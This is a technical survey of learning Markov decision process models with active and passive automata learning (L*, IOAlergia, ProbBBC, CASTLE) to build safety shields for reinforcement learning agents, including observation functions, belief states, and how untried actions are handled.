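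This version would separate the two ledges of the pit world immediately, because their cells for "fast" differ. Tappler and colleagues prove that it always finishes with the smallest correct model. But a teacher with perfect knowledge of the probabilities would already have the model, so the ideal version is mainly useful as a basis for designing a practical one.

### Learning from counts

In the practical version, the teacher is a program that runs the system and stores every trace. The cells hold counts, and the learner has four queries:

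- A frequency query returns how often each observation followed a given trace and action.
- A completeness query returns whether the stored traces contain enough tries of that action, according to a threshold the user sets.
- A refine query makes the teacher collect more traces where there are too few.
- An equivalence query makes the teacher look for a counterexample.

To answer a refine query, the teacher arranges the table's under-tested sequences in a tree. Each test attempt starts from the system's initial state, and the teacher picks randomly among the actions that stay in the tree until it reaches a leaf or gets an unexpected observation. In a small grid world, Tappler and colleagues made 300 attempts per query.

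Suppose the learner has the 2,000 episodes from the pit world and the threshold is 100 tries. Only tile B, with 50 fast and 50 slow crossings, is below the threshold, so the tree contains only paths that begin with "right". The learner runs about 100 more episodes there, which provide the 50 extra fast crossings needed for the Hoeffding test to tell the tiles apart. These episodes also lead to about 13 more falls.

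With a threshold of 50, the learner would have treated its data on B as complete and merged the tiles, as IOAlergia did. Active learning determines where the data come from but does not make the Hoeffding test more sensitive.

Tappler and colleagues add a condition that matters for rare accidents: if two cells both have enough data and one contains an observation that the other lacks, they count as different, whatever the frequencies. A tile with three falls in 100 crossings would become a separate state from a tile with none in 1,000, although the Hoeffding test would not distinguish them. The condition can also split a single state by chance. If an action has a 2% risk of a fall, there is a 13% chance of seeing no fall in 100 tries. A shield would then treat the action as risk-free in one copy of the state until a fall occurred there.

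When rows are compared by their counts, two rows can both be compatible with a third but not with each other, which can't happen with exact probabilities. For example, three ledges might each have 200 fast crossings, of which 5%, 15% and 25% ended in falls. With α = 0.05, the test detects only differences above 0.192, so the 15% ledge is compatible with both of the others, but those two differ by 0.20 and are incompatible. To group the rows into states, the learner takes the row with the most data as the representative of a state and adds every row compatible with it. It then repeats this with the remaining rows. A row compatible with several representatives joins the one with the most data.

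When the learner builds a hypothesis, it sends any action that still has too little data to an extra state labelled "chaos", which has no way out. As long as the hypothesis contains a path to chaos, the learner requests more refine queries and does not look for other counterexamples. A shield could treat chaos as unsafe, which would block every under-tested action.

Since no amount of sampling yields exact equality, the learner stops when few rows are ambiguous. It computes

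$$r=\frac{\text{number of rows compatible with exactly one representative}}{\text{number of rows}}$$

and stops once r reaches a set value, chaos is unreachable and a minimum number of rounds has passed. There is also a maximum number of rounds. On a slot machine with three spins and 109 states, learning stopped after about 1.6 million traces when the required value was 0.9, and after 7.5 million when it was 0.99. Both models had 109 states, but Tappler and colleagues suspect that the first had some wrong transitions. It put the best chance of keeping the game going for ten steps at 0.30. The second put it at 0.26, and the true value is 0.25.

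The ratio r can also be high when the learner has made a mistake. Once the learner has merged the two ledges, the row for B is compatible with only one representative, the merged ledge, so it counts as unambiguous. The ratio measures uncertainty about which known state a trace leads to, so it can't reveal a state the learner hasn't found yet.

### Tests in place of the equivalence query

The learner can't query a real system about whether a hypothesis is correct, so it has to run tests. A finite set of tests can prove that the hypothesis and the system are equivalent only if the system's number of states has a known upper bound. Without one, the system might have another state that only a longer test sequence would reveal.

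The W-method, which Chow published in 1978, turns such a limit into a list of tests for deterministic machines. Each test has three parts:

1. a sequence that reaches a state of the hypothesis, with or without one more action, so that the tests cover every transition
2. any sequence of up to k further actions, where k is the number of states the system might have beyond those in the hypothesis
3. a sequence from a set W, chosen so that any two states of the hypothesis respond differently to at least one member of W

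If the system passes every test and has at most k extra states, it is equivalent to the hypothesis.

The first hypothesis for the lamp box had two states. The lamp itself distinguishes them, so W only has to contain the empty sequence. With k = 0, the tests are the empty sequence, a, b, aa and ab. The wrong hypothesis passes them all, because k = 0 assumes that the box has no more states than the hypothesis, which is false. With k = 1, there are 11 tests, including aba and bb, both of which expose the error. Finding it is guaranteed only when k is at least 2, since the box has two more states than the hypothesis. Each additional state multiplies the number of tests roughly by the number of actions, so with four actions, allowing for ten extra states multiplies it by about a million.

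In an MDP, the tester would also have to repeat each test many times to compare frequencies. A complete set of tests exists in principle, because Tappler and colleagues prove that if the true MDP has n states and a hypothesis with at most n states differs from it, the difference shows up within n² + 1 actions. For a grid world with 35 states, the bound is 1,226 actions, and there are far too many sequences of that length to try.

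The teacher instead uses two checks that take less work. In the first, it looks for observations that the hypothesis rules out. It picks a state of the hypothesis at random and steers the system towards it, using the policy most likely to reach that state according to the hypothesis. In the experiments, a quarter of the actions were random so that the system sometimes left the known paths. In the second check, the teacher uses the stored traces to compare the frequencies of what follows each well-tested sequence with those for the state that the hypothesis assigns to it. The learner then adds the prefixes of any counterexample to the table, as in L*.

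These checks can miss events that take many steps to happen. Tappler and colleagues tried their algorithm on a protocol in which two computer processes flip coins until they agree on a value. The true model has 272 states, and the learned one had 163. With the worst possible order of steps, the processes finish without agreeing with probability 0.107, but in the learned model this probability was 0. A run of the protocol takes at least 14 steps, and each steered test had a one-in-four chance of stopping after every step, so only about 2% of these tests could have lasted that long. A shield built from this model would not block the steps that lead to disagreement.

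Random tests can support a weaker, statistical claim. Angluin derived a bound for this claim, but the bound only covers sequences drawn in the same way as the tests.

### Balancing the actions

*Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* describes an active learning method that does not use an observation table. The user fixes the number of states and supplies a first guess at the model. The Baum-Welch algorithm then computes how likely the system was to be in each hidden state at each step of every trace. It uses these likelihoods as fractional counts to re-estimate the transition probabilities, and repeats both steps until the model's fit to the data stops improving. The model need not be deterministic, so it could represent a pit world in which "left" can lead to either ledge.

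To choose the next test, the learner estimates how often it has taken each action from each state. Call this number $m_{sa}$ for state s and action a. The weight of action a in state s is then

$$w_s(a)=1-\frac{m_{sa}}{\sum_{b}m_{sb}}$$

so actions with few tries get high weights. When there are more than two actions, the weights have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Since the current state is hidden, the learner averages the weights over the states it might be in. In the pit world, the agent has gone left 1,900 times and right 100 times, so the next episode would go right with probability 0.95. But the rule only balances the actions within each state. It does not plan a route to a distant state that the agent has rarely visited.

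In two small test worlds, this strategy produced better models than random actions did from the same amount of data. On the 35-state grid world from the L* experiments, it used 1,200 traces, compared with 391,530 for L*, but the resulting 19-state Baum-Welch model was less accurate than the L* model. For example, the true best chance of reaching the goal within 16 steps without touching sand is 0.69. The L* model gave 0.68, and the Baum-Welch model gave 0.81. If sand were the hazard, the Baum-Welch model would make the trip look safer than it is.

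Another weakness of the method, which would be serious in a shield, is that a transition with probability 0 in the current model keeps that value in every later one, because each update multiplies the old probability by a factor. If the initial data contain no falls from a certain tile and the first model therefore rules them out, later falls will not correct the model. Starting with a model that gives every transition a nonzero probability would avoid this.

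### Steering the tests towards an outcome

The methods so far try to learn the whole system equally well. Shijubo and colleagues built a method for people who care about one particular outcome, such as a server crash. They call it probabilistic black-box checking, or ProbBBC, and it searches for the policy that makes the outcome as likely as possible. It works in a loop:

1. Learn an MDP with the practical version of L*.
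2. Compute the policy with the highest probability of the outcome in that MDP.
3. Run the policy on the real system many times and test whether the outcome occurs as often as the MDP predicts.
4. If it does not, look for the shortest stored trace whose frequency conflicts with the MDP, and return to the first step with this trace as a counterexample.
5. If it does, or if no such trace turns up, run random tests, making them longer as they keep finding nothing.

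To keep track of the current state, which the policy needs, ProbBBC runs the learned MDP alongside the system.

The number of runs in the third step determines how small an error it can detect. To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, a standard bound requires

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

runs. Shijubo and colleagues used 5,000, which gives an accuracy of about two percentage points at 95% confidence.

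Comparing predictions with real runs made a large difference on a slot machine where the aim was to get three bars in fewer than 14 steps. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.499. The policies ProbBBC found succeeded with probability 0.492 on average, compared with 0.005 after the same number of interactions without ProbBBC's third and fourth steps.

ProbBBC also did better than an earlier method by Aichernig and Tappler, which learns with IOAlergia and mostly follows the best policy it has found so far. In a grid world with 72 states, the best possible policy reaches the goal in time with probability 0.67. ProbBBC matched this, while the earlier method averaged 0.07 and in some runs never reached the goal. Shijubo and colleagues think the earlier method often gets stuck on a mediocre policy. On a message broker that sometimes crashes, however, it did about as well as ProbBBC at finding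 inputs that cause the crash.

For a shield, the relevant outcome would be an accident. In the merged model of the pit world, "fast" has a 6% risk on either ledge. If ProbBBC happened to choose the policy "right, fast", the agent would fall in 25% of the runs, and the comparison would reveal the merged state. However, the agent would fall about 1,250 times over the 5,000 runs. Even then, the policy with the highest risk only visits part of the environment, whereas a shield has to judge actions wherever the agent might go.

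### What a shield would require

L* starts every test in the same initial state, so the system has to be reset after each one. Simulated reinforcement learning usually resets between episodes anyway, but on a physical machine the number of resets becomes a problem. The 35-state grid world took 391,530 traces, which at a minute each would be about nine months of continuous operation. Tappler and colleagues calculate that the longer slot machine run would have taken 42 hours of testing even at 20 milliseconds per trace.

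The learner must also be free to choose the actions. An agent in training chooses them to earn reward, and a shield removes some of the options, so an active learner would need its own test episodes without the shield. If the shield stayed on, the cells for the blocked actions would never fill, so the hypothesis would keep its path to chaos and learning would end only at the maximum number of rounds.

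The hardest requirement to meet is that the learner must be allowed to cause accidents. With a threshold of 100 tries, the learner will cross the icy ledge fast about 100 times and fall about 25 times. An agent that learns from its falls will start to avoid the ledge, but refine queries direct the learner to the actions with the fewest tries, which are often the ones a sensible agent avoids.

Meeting these demands usually requires a simulator. Learning is still useful there, because a simulator is often a large program that engineers can run but can't convert into a small MDP. However, a shield learned this way will repeat the simulator's mistakes. For example, if the real ledge is icy but the simulated one isn't, testing in the simulator won't reveal the ice.

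No published shield seems to use a model from active automata learning. Tappler and colleagues' 2022 paper on shielding mentions their L*-based algorithm as a possible basis for shields, but they build their own shields with IOAlergia, a passive learner. One likely reason is that an agent in training produces traces anyway, so a passive learner gets its data without extra tests.

The most similar methods choose their samples but are given the states in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each combination of state and action in a simulator, up to 20,000 times. In one variant, they don't know which transitions exist, but they assume a minimum probability for any that do. Like the W-method's limit on extra states, this assumption makes a finite number of tests sufficient. Without it, no number of safe crossings could rule out falling, but if every possible outcome has a probability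 of at least 1%, 300 crossings without a fall are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence.

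## What should the learner observe?

Automata learning finds the states, but someone must first choose the observations. In the pit world, these are words like "ledge" and "pit". A real agent might receive coordinates, sensor readings or camera images, much of which has nothing to do with safety. An observation function, written Z, reduces each environment state to the safety-relevant facts given to the learner. The agent still trains on the full state.

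For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the destination, since neither affects whether the drone hits a building. Tappler and colleagues assume the user supplies Z. The user therefore has to know which facts affect safety, even though the method needs no model of the environment.

### Terrain and pits instead of coordinates

In Tappler and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent records its coordinates, actions and rewards. Before each round of learning, a program drops the rewards and replaces each pair of coordinates with the tile's terrain and the directions in which a neighbouring tile is a pit. This is the smallest of their "zigzag" worlds, with letters for the terrain:

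| | x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | c | c | c | c | c | pit | pit | c |
| y = 1 | c | c | a | a | c | b | b | goal |
| y = 0 | start | c | pit | pit | c | e | e | e |

The tiles marked a and b are slippery, so a move from them sometimes goes in a direction the agent did not choose. Tile (1, 0), next to the start, and tile (4, 2), in the top row, both become (c, {pit-right}).

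The map's 20 safe tiles produce only 8 different observations. Eight of the tiles border a pit, and a learner that saw coordinates would need a fall from each of them to learn every danger. Under Z, those eight tiles produce four observations, so four falls could be enough. A fall from (1, 0) is evidence about (4, 2), even if the agent has never visited (4, 2).

This version of Z helps the learner a lot. If the observation includes a pit on the right, the learner has little left to learn about moving right except how reliably the move works. A robot would need a sensor that detects a pit from the next tile.

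### What a coarse function hides

At a minimum, Z must show whether the agent has violated the specification. If pits looked like solid ground, the traces would record no accidents to learn from.

If Z left out the terrain, a slippery tile above a pit would look the same as a solid one, as with the two ledges, even though a sideways move can end in a fall only on the slippery tile.

A model can use a single state for each observation only if states that look alike also behave alike. Formally, whenever Z(s) = Z(t), every action a must lead to every observation o with the same probability from s as from t:

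$$\sum_{s':\,Z(s')=o}P(s,a,s')=\sum_{s':\,Z(s')=o}P(t,a,s')$$

The zigzag world does not meet this condition. Seven of its tiles have terrain c and no pit beside them. Moving right from (0, 1) leads to another of these tiles, but moving right from (1, 1) leads to slippery terrain a, and from (4, 1) to slippery terrain b. The learner can't predict the result of "right" from the current observation alone, so it has to use the history. Even (1, 0) and (4, 2) differ, because moving left from one leads to the start and from the other to an ordinary tile.

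With enough data, IOAlergia would give most of these tiles their own states. Z therefore reduces the number of observations far more than the number of states in a correct model. The learner pools experience mainly early in training, when it has too few traces to tell the tiles apart and wrong merges are most likely.

### Why hidden state makes the model grow

The history determines which tile the agent is on as long as every move works as intended, but it may not if the agent can slip. Suppose the agent on tile (2, 1) tries to go up but sometimes slides left. It lands on (2, 2) or (1, 1), and both produce the observation "terrain c, no pits". The same history can lead to either tile, so the observed world is no longer a deterministic labelled MDP, even though the world with coordinates was one.

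IOAlergia can only output deterministic models. Tappler and colleagues compare what it does here to building a belief model from a partially observable MDP, which is an MDP whose states the agent sees only through observations. A belief assigns each hidden state the probability that the environment is in it, given the history so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ in a state s′ that produces o is

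$$b'(s')=\frac{\sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s'':\,Z(s'')=o}\sum_s b(s)\,P(s,a,s'')}$$

and the belief in every other state is 0. Each action and observation together lead to exactly one new belief, so a model that uses beliefs as its states is deterministic. The cost is that a few hidden states can produce a very large number of beliefs.

For example, suppose "left" in the pit world leads to tile A or tile B with equal probability. The ledges are long, and the agent can inch forward before deciding how to cross. Each small step causes a slight slide with probability 0.1 on A and 0.5 on icy B, and the agent's sensors detect the slide. The risk of "fast" is still 0.05 on A and 0.25 on B.

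| Observed so far | Probability of being on B | Risk of "fast" |
|---|---|---|
| no steps yet | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| one steady step | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| two steady steps | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| three steady steps | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| one slide | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Even with only two tiles, ten small steps can produce 66 different beliefs, each with its own risk. An exact deterministic model would need a state for each belief. IOAlergia splits histories to approximate this belief model as closely as the data allow, without calculating the beliefs themselves.

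The additional states can improve a shield. For example, a shield with a fixed risk limit of 10% would block "fast" at first and allow it after two steady steps. However, the additional states leave less data for each state. *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) combines IOAlergia's models with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to help the agent itself in environments that hide part of their state.

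Engineers who already have a partially observable model can compute a shield from it. Könighofer and colleagues explain that exact solutions are hard or even impossible to compute, but a cautious shield can instead allow only some of the safe actions. Engineers can't compute a shield this way if they don't know which hidden states the environment has.

### Model sizes in the "walls" worlds

Tappler and colleagues measured how large the learned models became in eight worlds called "walls", where the agent must navigate around walls and pits. They ran IOAlergia after every 1,000 episodes, up to 30,000, and compared the number of learned states with the number of tiles, averaging the results over 30 repetitions.

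The models generally grew during training. In the three smallest worlds, they ended up with slightly more states than the environment had tiles, so a table with one row per tile would have been more compact. In the five larger worlds, they had fewer states than the environment had tiles.

Tappler and colleagues give two reasons for the oversized models. IOAlergia is guaranteed to learn the right model only as the amount of data grows without bound, and Z hides information, which forces the learner to add states. They consider the second reason more important.

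The smaller models in the larger worlds could mean either that Z removed a lot of irrelevant detail or that the learner merged too many states and had not yet learned many of the differences between tiles. Every world got the same number of episodes, so the larger ones had less data per tile, and IOAlergia merges more when data are scarce.

The shields helped most where the model was much smaller than the environment. Tappler and colleagues hope this will let the method scale, and they expect small safety models to suffice even for agents that see high-resolution images. But agents without a shield also struggled most in the larger environments, so the size of the model may not explain the benefit.

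### Car positions and camera images

Waga and colleagues handled environments other than grids by defining a separate set of simplified observations for each one. Only the shield used these, and the agent kept its original observations.

In one environment, a simulated car drives around an arena of 480 × 480 pixels. The shield observes which of 64 60 × 60-pixel squares the car is in, which of eight 45-degree intervals its heading falls in, and whether it has just hit a wall. Position and heading together have 512 combinations.

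The heading intervals lose no information, because each turn changes the heading by exactly 45 degrees, but the squares lose information about the car's position. Going straight moves the car 30 pixels, half the width of a square. A car driving parallel to a square's sides therefore stays in the same square for one step and leaves it on the next, even though the observation and the action are the same both times. RPNI can handle this by using two states for one observation. The car always starts in the same place and moves without randomness, so each sequence of actions leads to one exact position.

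For two environments with camera images, Waga and colleagues wrote rules that check the colours of certain pixels. In a racing game, the rules reduce an image of 96 × 96 pixels to two facts:

- whether the car is on the road, on the grass or out of the arena
- whether the road ahead curves left, curves right or is straight

That leaves nine possible observations. None includes the car's speed, so the learner has to infer it from earlier acceleration and braking. In the other environment, a robot walks along a pavement, and the rules record whether it is in the roadway or facing a wall, where it sees a traffic cone, whether it sees the goal, and whether there is a wall in the centre of the image.

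### Clustering continuous observations

Hand-written rules are hard to devise when a state consists of several continuous measurements and nobody knows which combinations matter. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, derive the observations from data instead. Their method, CASTLE, starts with 2,500 episodes recorded from an agent that has already learned the task, though not necessarily well. It then turns each raw state into a discrete label:

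1. It reduces the number of measurements, if there are many. One option is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the combinations of measurements that best predict the agent's actions. Alternatively, a person picks features and checks that a small decision tree can predict the actions from them about as well as from the full state.
2. It rescales the remaining values so that each has mean 0 and variance 1.
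3. It groups the states with k-means, an algorithm that places k centre points among the data and assigns each state to the nearest one. The number of the group, or cluster, becomes the observation.
4. It adds the label "goal" or "bad" to states where an episode succeeds or fails, and labels every starting state "init".

IOAlergia then learns an MDP from the relabelled traces. CASTLE computes the policy most likely to reach the goal in this MDP, runs it for 50 episodes, adds the new traces and learns the MDP again. It usually repeats this for 25 rounds.

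Clustering makes the current state uncertain. The environment may move to a cluster that the model does not predict, especially in early rounds. CASTLE therefore keeps a belief over at most four model states while it runs a policy. It gives more weight to states whose cluster centre is close to the actual measurements.

Tappler and colleagues tested CASTLE on four standard control tasks: swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car), and balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole).

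| Task | Measurements | Clusters | Learned states | Result of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 256 | 472 | reached the target within 100 steps in 42% of episodes, within 130 in 82% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 512 | 1,122 | landed in 81% of episodes |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 256 | 363 | average reward −136, against −110 for the agent that supplied the traces |
| Cartpole | 4 | 128 | 213 | average reward 195, the level that counts as solved |

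Without clustering, almost every recorded state would have been unique, and the models would have had between 210,000 and 560,000 states. The learned models had about 1.4 to 2.2 states per cluster, because IOAlergia split some clusters into several states. More clusters gave better policies but made learning slower.

Human knowledge about what to observe still made a large difference. The figures for Acrobot and Lunar Lander come from hand-picked features. With LDA instead, the success rate dropped from 82% to 35% on the easier Acrobot target and from 81% to 35% on Lunar Lander.

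CASTLE learns models for control rather than shielding, and mentions using them to detect unsafe behaviour only as future work. Its first step keeps the measurements that predict the agent's actions. These may not be the ones that predict accidents, so a shield would probably need a different first step. For example, if an agent crosses icy and dry ledges at the same speed, its actions contain no information about the ice. Traces from a skilled agent also contain few accidents, so the model would have little data on the states where a shield matters most.

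*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) builds shields for continuous environments by dividing the space into regions rather than learning the states. It gives each transition between regions a range of probabilities. If a region contains both safer and more dangerous points, the range has to cover both, so the shield becomes more cautious. Smaller regions narrow the ranges, so the shield can allow more actions.

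### Later work on discrete world models

In the July 2026 lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) planned to discuss "recent progress in learning discrete world models". A world model describes how the environment responds to actions. The abstract cites no papers, and the selected publications on Könighofer's university page include none on learning such models, so it is unclear which work the lecture covered.

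Two recent papers learn discrete models of an environment, although neither abstract mentions shields. *Neurosymbolic World Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Hernandez Cano, Perroni-Scharf and Dhir, 2025) constructs finite-state machines from continuous, non-visual data and uses them for reinforcement learning. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) trains a model to describe each state with a list of yes-or-no values. The training rewards accurate predictions of the next list and pushes the values to vary and to be independent of each other, so that they don't all encode the same fact. For a shield, the list would also have to record rare dangers, which may have little effect on average prediction accuracy.

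*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model from the code of a grid world, so the user does not have to learn the model or write it by hand. This works only if the code is available and describes the environment correctly.

Other researchers use neural networks to learn what to observe. Brorholt and colleagues' August 2026 overview of adaptive shields includes a method by Goodall and colleagues that estimates risk by simulating possible futures in a learned, compressed version of the environment. It also includes a shield by Bethell and colleagues that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input. The only automata learning approach the overview covers is Tappler and colleagues' 2022 work, which relies on a hand-written observation function.

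## How does a learned model become a running shield?

The observation function and IOAlergia turn recorded episodes into an MDP. To shield an agent with this MDP, a program has to compute which actions are safe in each learned state and track which learned state the agent is in. It also needs a rule for actions that no trace contains, which are most actions early in training.

### The training loop

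Tappler and colleagues train the agent in rounds. Before the first round there are no data, so the model has a single state that every action leads back to, and the shield allows everything. Each round then has three steps:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes of at most 200 steps each, choosing only among the actions that the current shield allows.
2. IOAlergia learns a new model from all the traces so far, including those from earlier rounds.
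3. A program computes the safety values in the new model and builds the shield for the next round.

Their experiments run for 30 rounds. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate among those the shield allows, but sometimes picks one of the allowed actions at random. According to Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), which describes the method in more detail, the agent starts with 40% random choices, and this share shrinks to about 2% by the end of the 30,000 episodes.

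The agent's table is indexed by coordinates, so it can be kept when IOAlergia replaces the model. In *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models*, the agent's table is indexed partly by the learned states, so after each relearning the program has to clear the table and replay every recorded episode to refill it.

The shield doesn't change during a round, so an accident can't affect it until the round ends. If the agent crosses fast from the icy ledge in 100 of the 1,000 episodes, it will fall about 25 times before the shield can block that action, although the penalties may teach the agent to avoid crossing fast sooner. Shorter rounds would help, but IOAlergia would have to run more often.

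### Computing the safety values with Tempest

For the third step, Tappler and colleagues use Tempest. Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *TEMPEST*, describe it as the first available tool for computing shields. It extends Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which is a program that calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a specification. The user supplies a model and one line that describes the shield. For the grid worlds, the line would be:

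$$\langle \text{PreSafety},\ \lambda=0.95\rangle\ \langle\langle \text{shield}\rangle\rangle\ P_{\max=?}\,[\,G^{\le 2}\ \neg\text{pit}\,]$$

The part on the right is the query for the highest probability of avoiding pits for two steps, and λ is the relative threshold. "PreSafety" selects a preemptive shield, while "PostSafety" would select a post-posed one. The user can also set a fixed minimum for the safety value. The output lists the allowed actions for each state, with their safety values.

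Tempest works on models with discrete states. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool for hybrid systems, which combine discrete and continuous behaviour. A learned MDP has finitely many states even if the real environment is continuous, so Tempest is enough.

The shield calculation needs an outcome for every action in every state, but a model learned from traces usually has gaps. *Extract MDP model to PRISM*, a discussion thread for AALpy users, recommends filling these gaps before exporting the model to a model checker. The example code sends every missing transition to a sink, a state with no way out. How the user fills the gaps determines how the shield treats untried actions.

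### Following the agent through the model

Tempest's output is organised by learned state, so the program steps through the learned model in parallel with the real environment. At the start of each episode, it sets the model to its initial state. In the pit world, the shield allows both "left" and "right" there. The agent goes right and observes "ledge". The program then looks for a state labelled "ledge" that "right" can lead to. In the correct five-state model, that state is B, where the shield allows only "slow".

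IOAlergia's models are deterministic labelled MDPs, so from any given state, an action and the observation that follows it lead to at most one next state. The program therefore doesn't need the transition probabilities at run time. It looks up the next state, and then the actions allowed in that state.

Sometimes there is no such state. Merging redirects branches but never deletes them, so every recorded trace has a path through the model. A successor is therefore missing only if none of the histories merged into the current state contains that observation after that action, which can easily happen with rare outcomes.

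Tappler and colleagues' pseudocode moves the model to the successor with the matching label but doesn't specify what to do if no successor matches. The version in Muškardin's thesis also omits this case.

During training, Tappler and colleagues fill in each untried action with a self-loop, a transition back to the same state, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent in the zigzag world has never moved right from (1, 1), a tile with terrain c. The self-loop predicts that it will observe terrain c again, but it arrives on slippery terrain a, so the model has no matching successor. An untried move right from (0, 1) is worse in one respect. It leads to another tile that looks the same, so the observation matches the self-loop and the program continues as if the agent had not moved. The error goes undetected until a later observation doesn't fit the model.

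*Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* does specify a rule for when no successor matches. The program keeps the last state it could identify and marks it as undefined until the episode ends. The agent sees the mark, so it can learn separate reward estimates for the unfamiliar region. If the region is rewarding, the agent returns, and the new traces fill the gap in the next model.

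This works less well for a shield, which would keep applying the verdicts for a state the agent has left. A shield could instead allow every action for the rest of the episode, which removes the protection but still produces data. After training, it might be better to stop the agent, if stopping is safe. The shield could also jump to a learned state with the current observation. CASTLE takes a similar but more careful approach by keeping a belief over several states.

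### One untried action under three rules

Suppose the agent in the pit world has always gone right and crossed slowly. It has made 100 slow crossings from B and fallen twice. It has never tried "fast", which a correct shield would block.

Tappler and colleagues handle untried actions in two ways. During training, they model each one as a self-loop, on the assumption that an action with unknown effects leaves the agent as safe as it was. For the final shield, which stays in use after training, they propose sending untried actions to a violating sink, a state that counts as a breach of the specification.

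Waga and colleagues use a third rule, which sends unseen transitions to a safe sink, where no violation can occur. In the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, an action with no recorded outcome is blocked, because no transition keeps the agent in the winning region. Waga and colleagues object that a shield should interfere as little as possible, and that this one would interfere without any evidence of danger. Their rule still blocks an action if any recorded response of the environment to it leads to a violation. Applying the rule to the pit world would require sensors that detect whether the agent slipped, so that a slip could count as the environment's move.

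The table shows the results for a horizon of one step and λ = 0.95.

| Rule | "slow" (2 falls in 100) | "fast" (never tried) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-loop | value 0.98, allowed | value 1, allowed |
| Violating sink | value 0.98, allowed | value 0, blocked |
| Safe sink | blocked, because a recorded slip led to the pit | allowed, because no recorded response led to a violation |

Only the violating sink gives the correct verdicts. The safe sink gets both actions wrong because Waga and colleagues' shield blocks any action with a known risk but allows those with unknown risks. After the first slip in a fast crossing, the shield would also block "fast". B would then no longer be in the winning region, so the shield would block "right" at the start.

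The water tank suits this rule better. If the controller opens the valve at 98 litres, four combinations of inflow and outflow are equally likely, and only one of them, 2 litres in and none out, fills the tank immediately. The shield allows the action until that combination appears in the data. After that, it blocks the action, however many harmless responses the data contain.

### Side effects of the rules

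The self-loop gives an untried action a safety value of 1 at every horizon, because in the model an agent could repeat the action forever and never leave the ledge. This raises the threshold for the other actions from 0.931 to 0.95. "Slow" still passes in the example, but if 10 of the 100 slow crossings had ended in falls, its value would be 0.90 and the shield would block it. The agent could then choose only "fast", the one action with no data.

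The optimism also affects earlier decisions. As long as one action on the ledge is untried, the model contains a perfectly safe way to continue from there, so the shield has no reason to block the move to the ledge. The same is true of the safe sink. If all four actions in a dead end lead to a fall, the shield will keep letting the agent in until it has tried all four.

The violating sink needs an exception for states where episodes end. An episode ends once the agent reaches the far side of the pit, so no trace contains an action taken there. If the program sent these missing actions to the violating sink, the model would predict a violation one step after every successful crossing. With a horizon of two steps, the shield would then rate a successful crossing as badly as a fall.

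The sink's label matters too. The specification G(¬pit) forbids only states labelled "pit". If the sink has a different label and the user doesn't extend the specification to forbid that label, the model checker will treat the sink as safe, and the shield will be optimistic even though the user asked for a cautious one.

### Too little data or too many accidents

If the violating sink were in use from the start of training, the agent would never get to try "fast" at B once it had data on "slow" there. No new trace would contain "fast" at B, so the next model would send it to the sink again. The agent would lose nothing by this on the icy ledge, but on tile A the shield would permanently block a crossing it should allow. In a larger world, it could close off every route the agent hadn't happened to try early on. Muškardin gives this as the reason not to use the violating sink during training.

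If the shield required a fixed minimum safety value, training could not begin, because all actions would start with the value 0 and the shield would block them. The relative threshold avoids this because it compares each action with the best one available. If every action has the value 0, the threshold is also 0 and the shield allows them all. The cautious rule can therefore produce a permissive shield in states where the agent has not tried any action.

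The optimistic rules let the agent keep collecting data, but they can't prevent the first accident with an action unless state merging supplies evidence of the danger from another state. Merging can also make an action look safer than it is. If the agent had made many fast crossings from A and none from B, IOAlergia could merge the tiles and assign A's 5% risk to both. None of the three rules would then apply, because the merged state has data on "fast".

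Switching to the violating sink after training is a reasonable compromise, but it blocks only actions with no data. A first fast crossing from B succeeds with probability 0.75. If the data contained only that one successful crossing, the estimated risk would be zero, and the final shield would allow "fast". The practical version of L* is stricter because it sends an action to its "chaos" state until the number of tries reaches a threshold.

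The worst-case shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is more gradual. With no samples of "fast", its set of possible probabilities would have to include a fall with probability 1, so the shield would treat the action much as the violating sink does. More samples would shrink the set, and the shield would allow the action once the worst remaining case was acceptable. Blocking the action doesn't deprive the learner of samples, because the shielded agent doesn't have to collect them.

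### What the computation costs

Tappler and colleagues run IOAlergia from scratch in every round. The agent records 30,000 traces over the 30 rounds, but IOAlergia processes 465,000 in total because it rereads earlier traces each round. The last run can process up to six million steps. Tappler and colleagues report no running times, but the experiments in Muškardin's thesis ran on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory, which suggests that the computation was manageable for grid worlds.

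Computing the safety values is probably the part that needs less computation. With a horizon of two, Tempest only has to go through the model's states twice. Pranger and colleagues used it on much larger problems, computing shields with a 14-step horizon for warehouse robots from models with between 5,184 and 186,624 states.

Waga and colleagues did measure the running time. They trained agents in seven environments, with 30 runs for each method, on a server where each run had eight processors and a graphics card. These are the average times for training and testing together, in minutes:

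| Environment | No shield | Learned shield | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 31 | 101 | 70 |
| Grid with two robots | 3 | 76 | 73 |
| CliffWalk | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Taxi | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Self-driving car | 14 | 168 | 154 |
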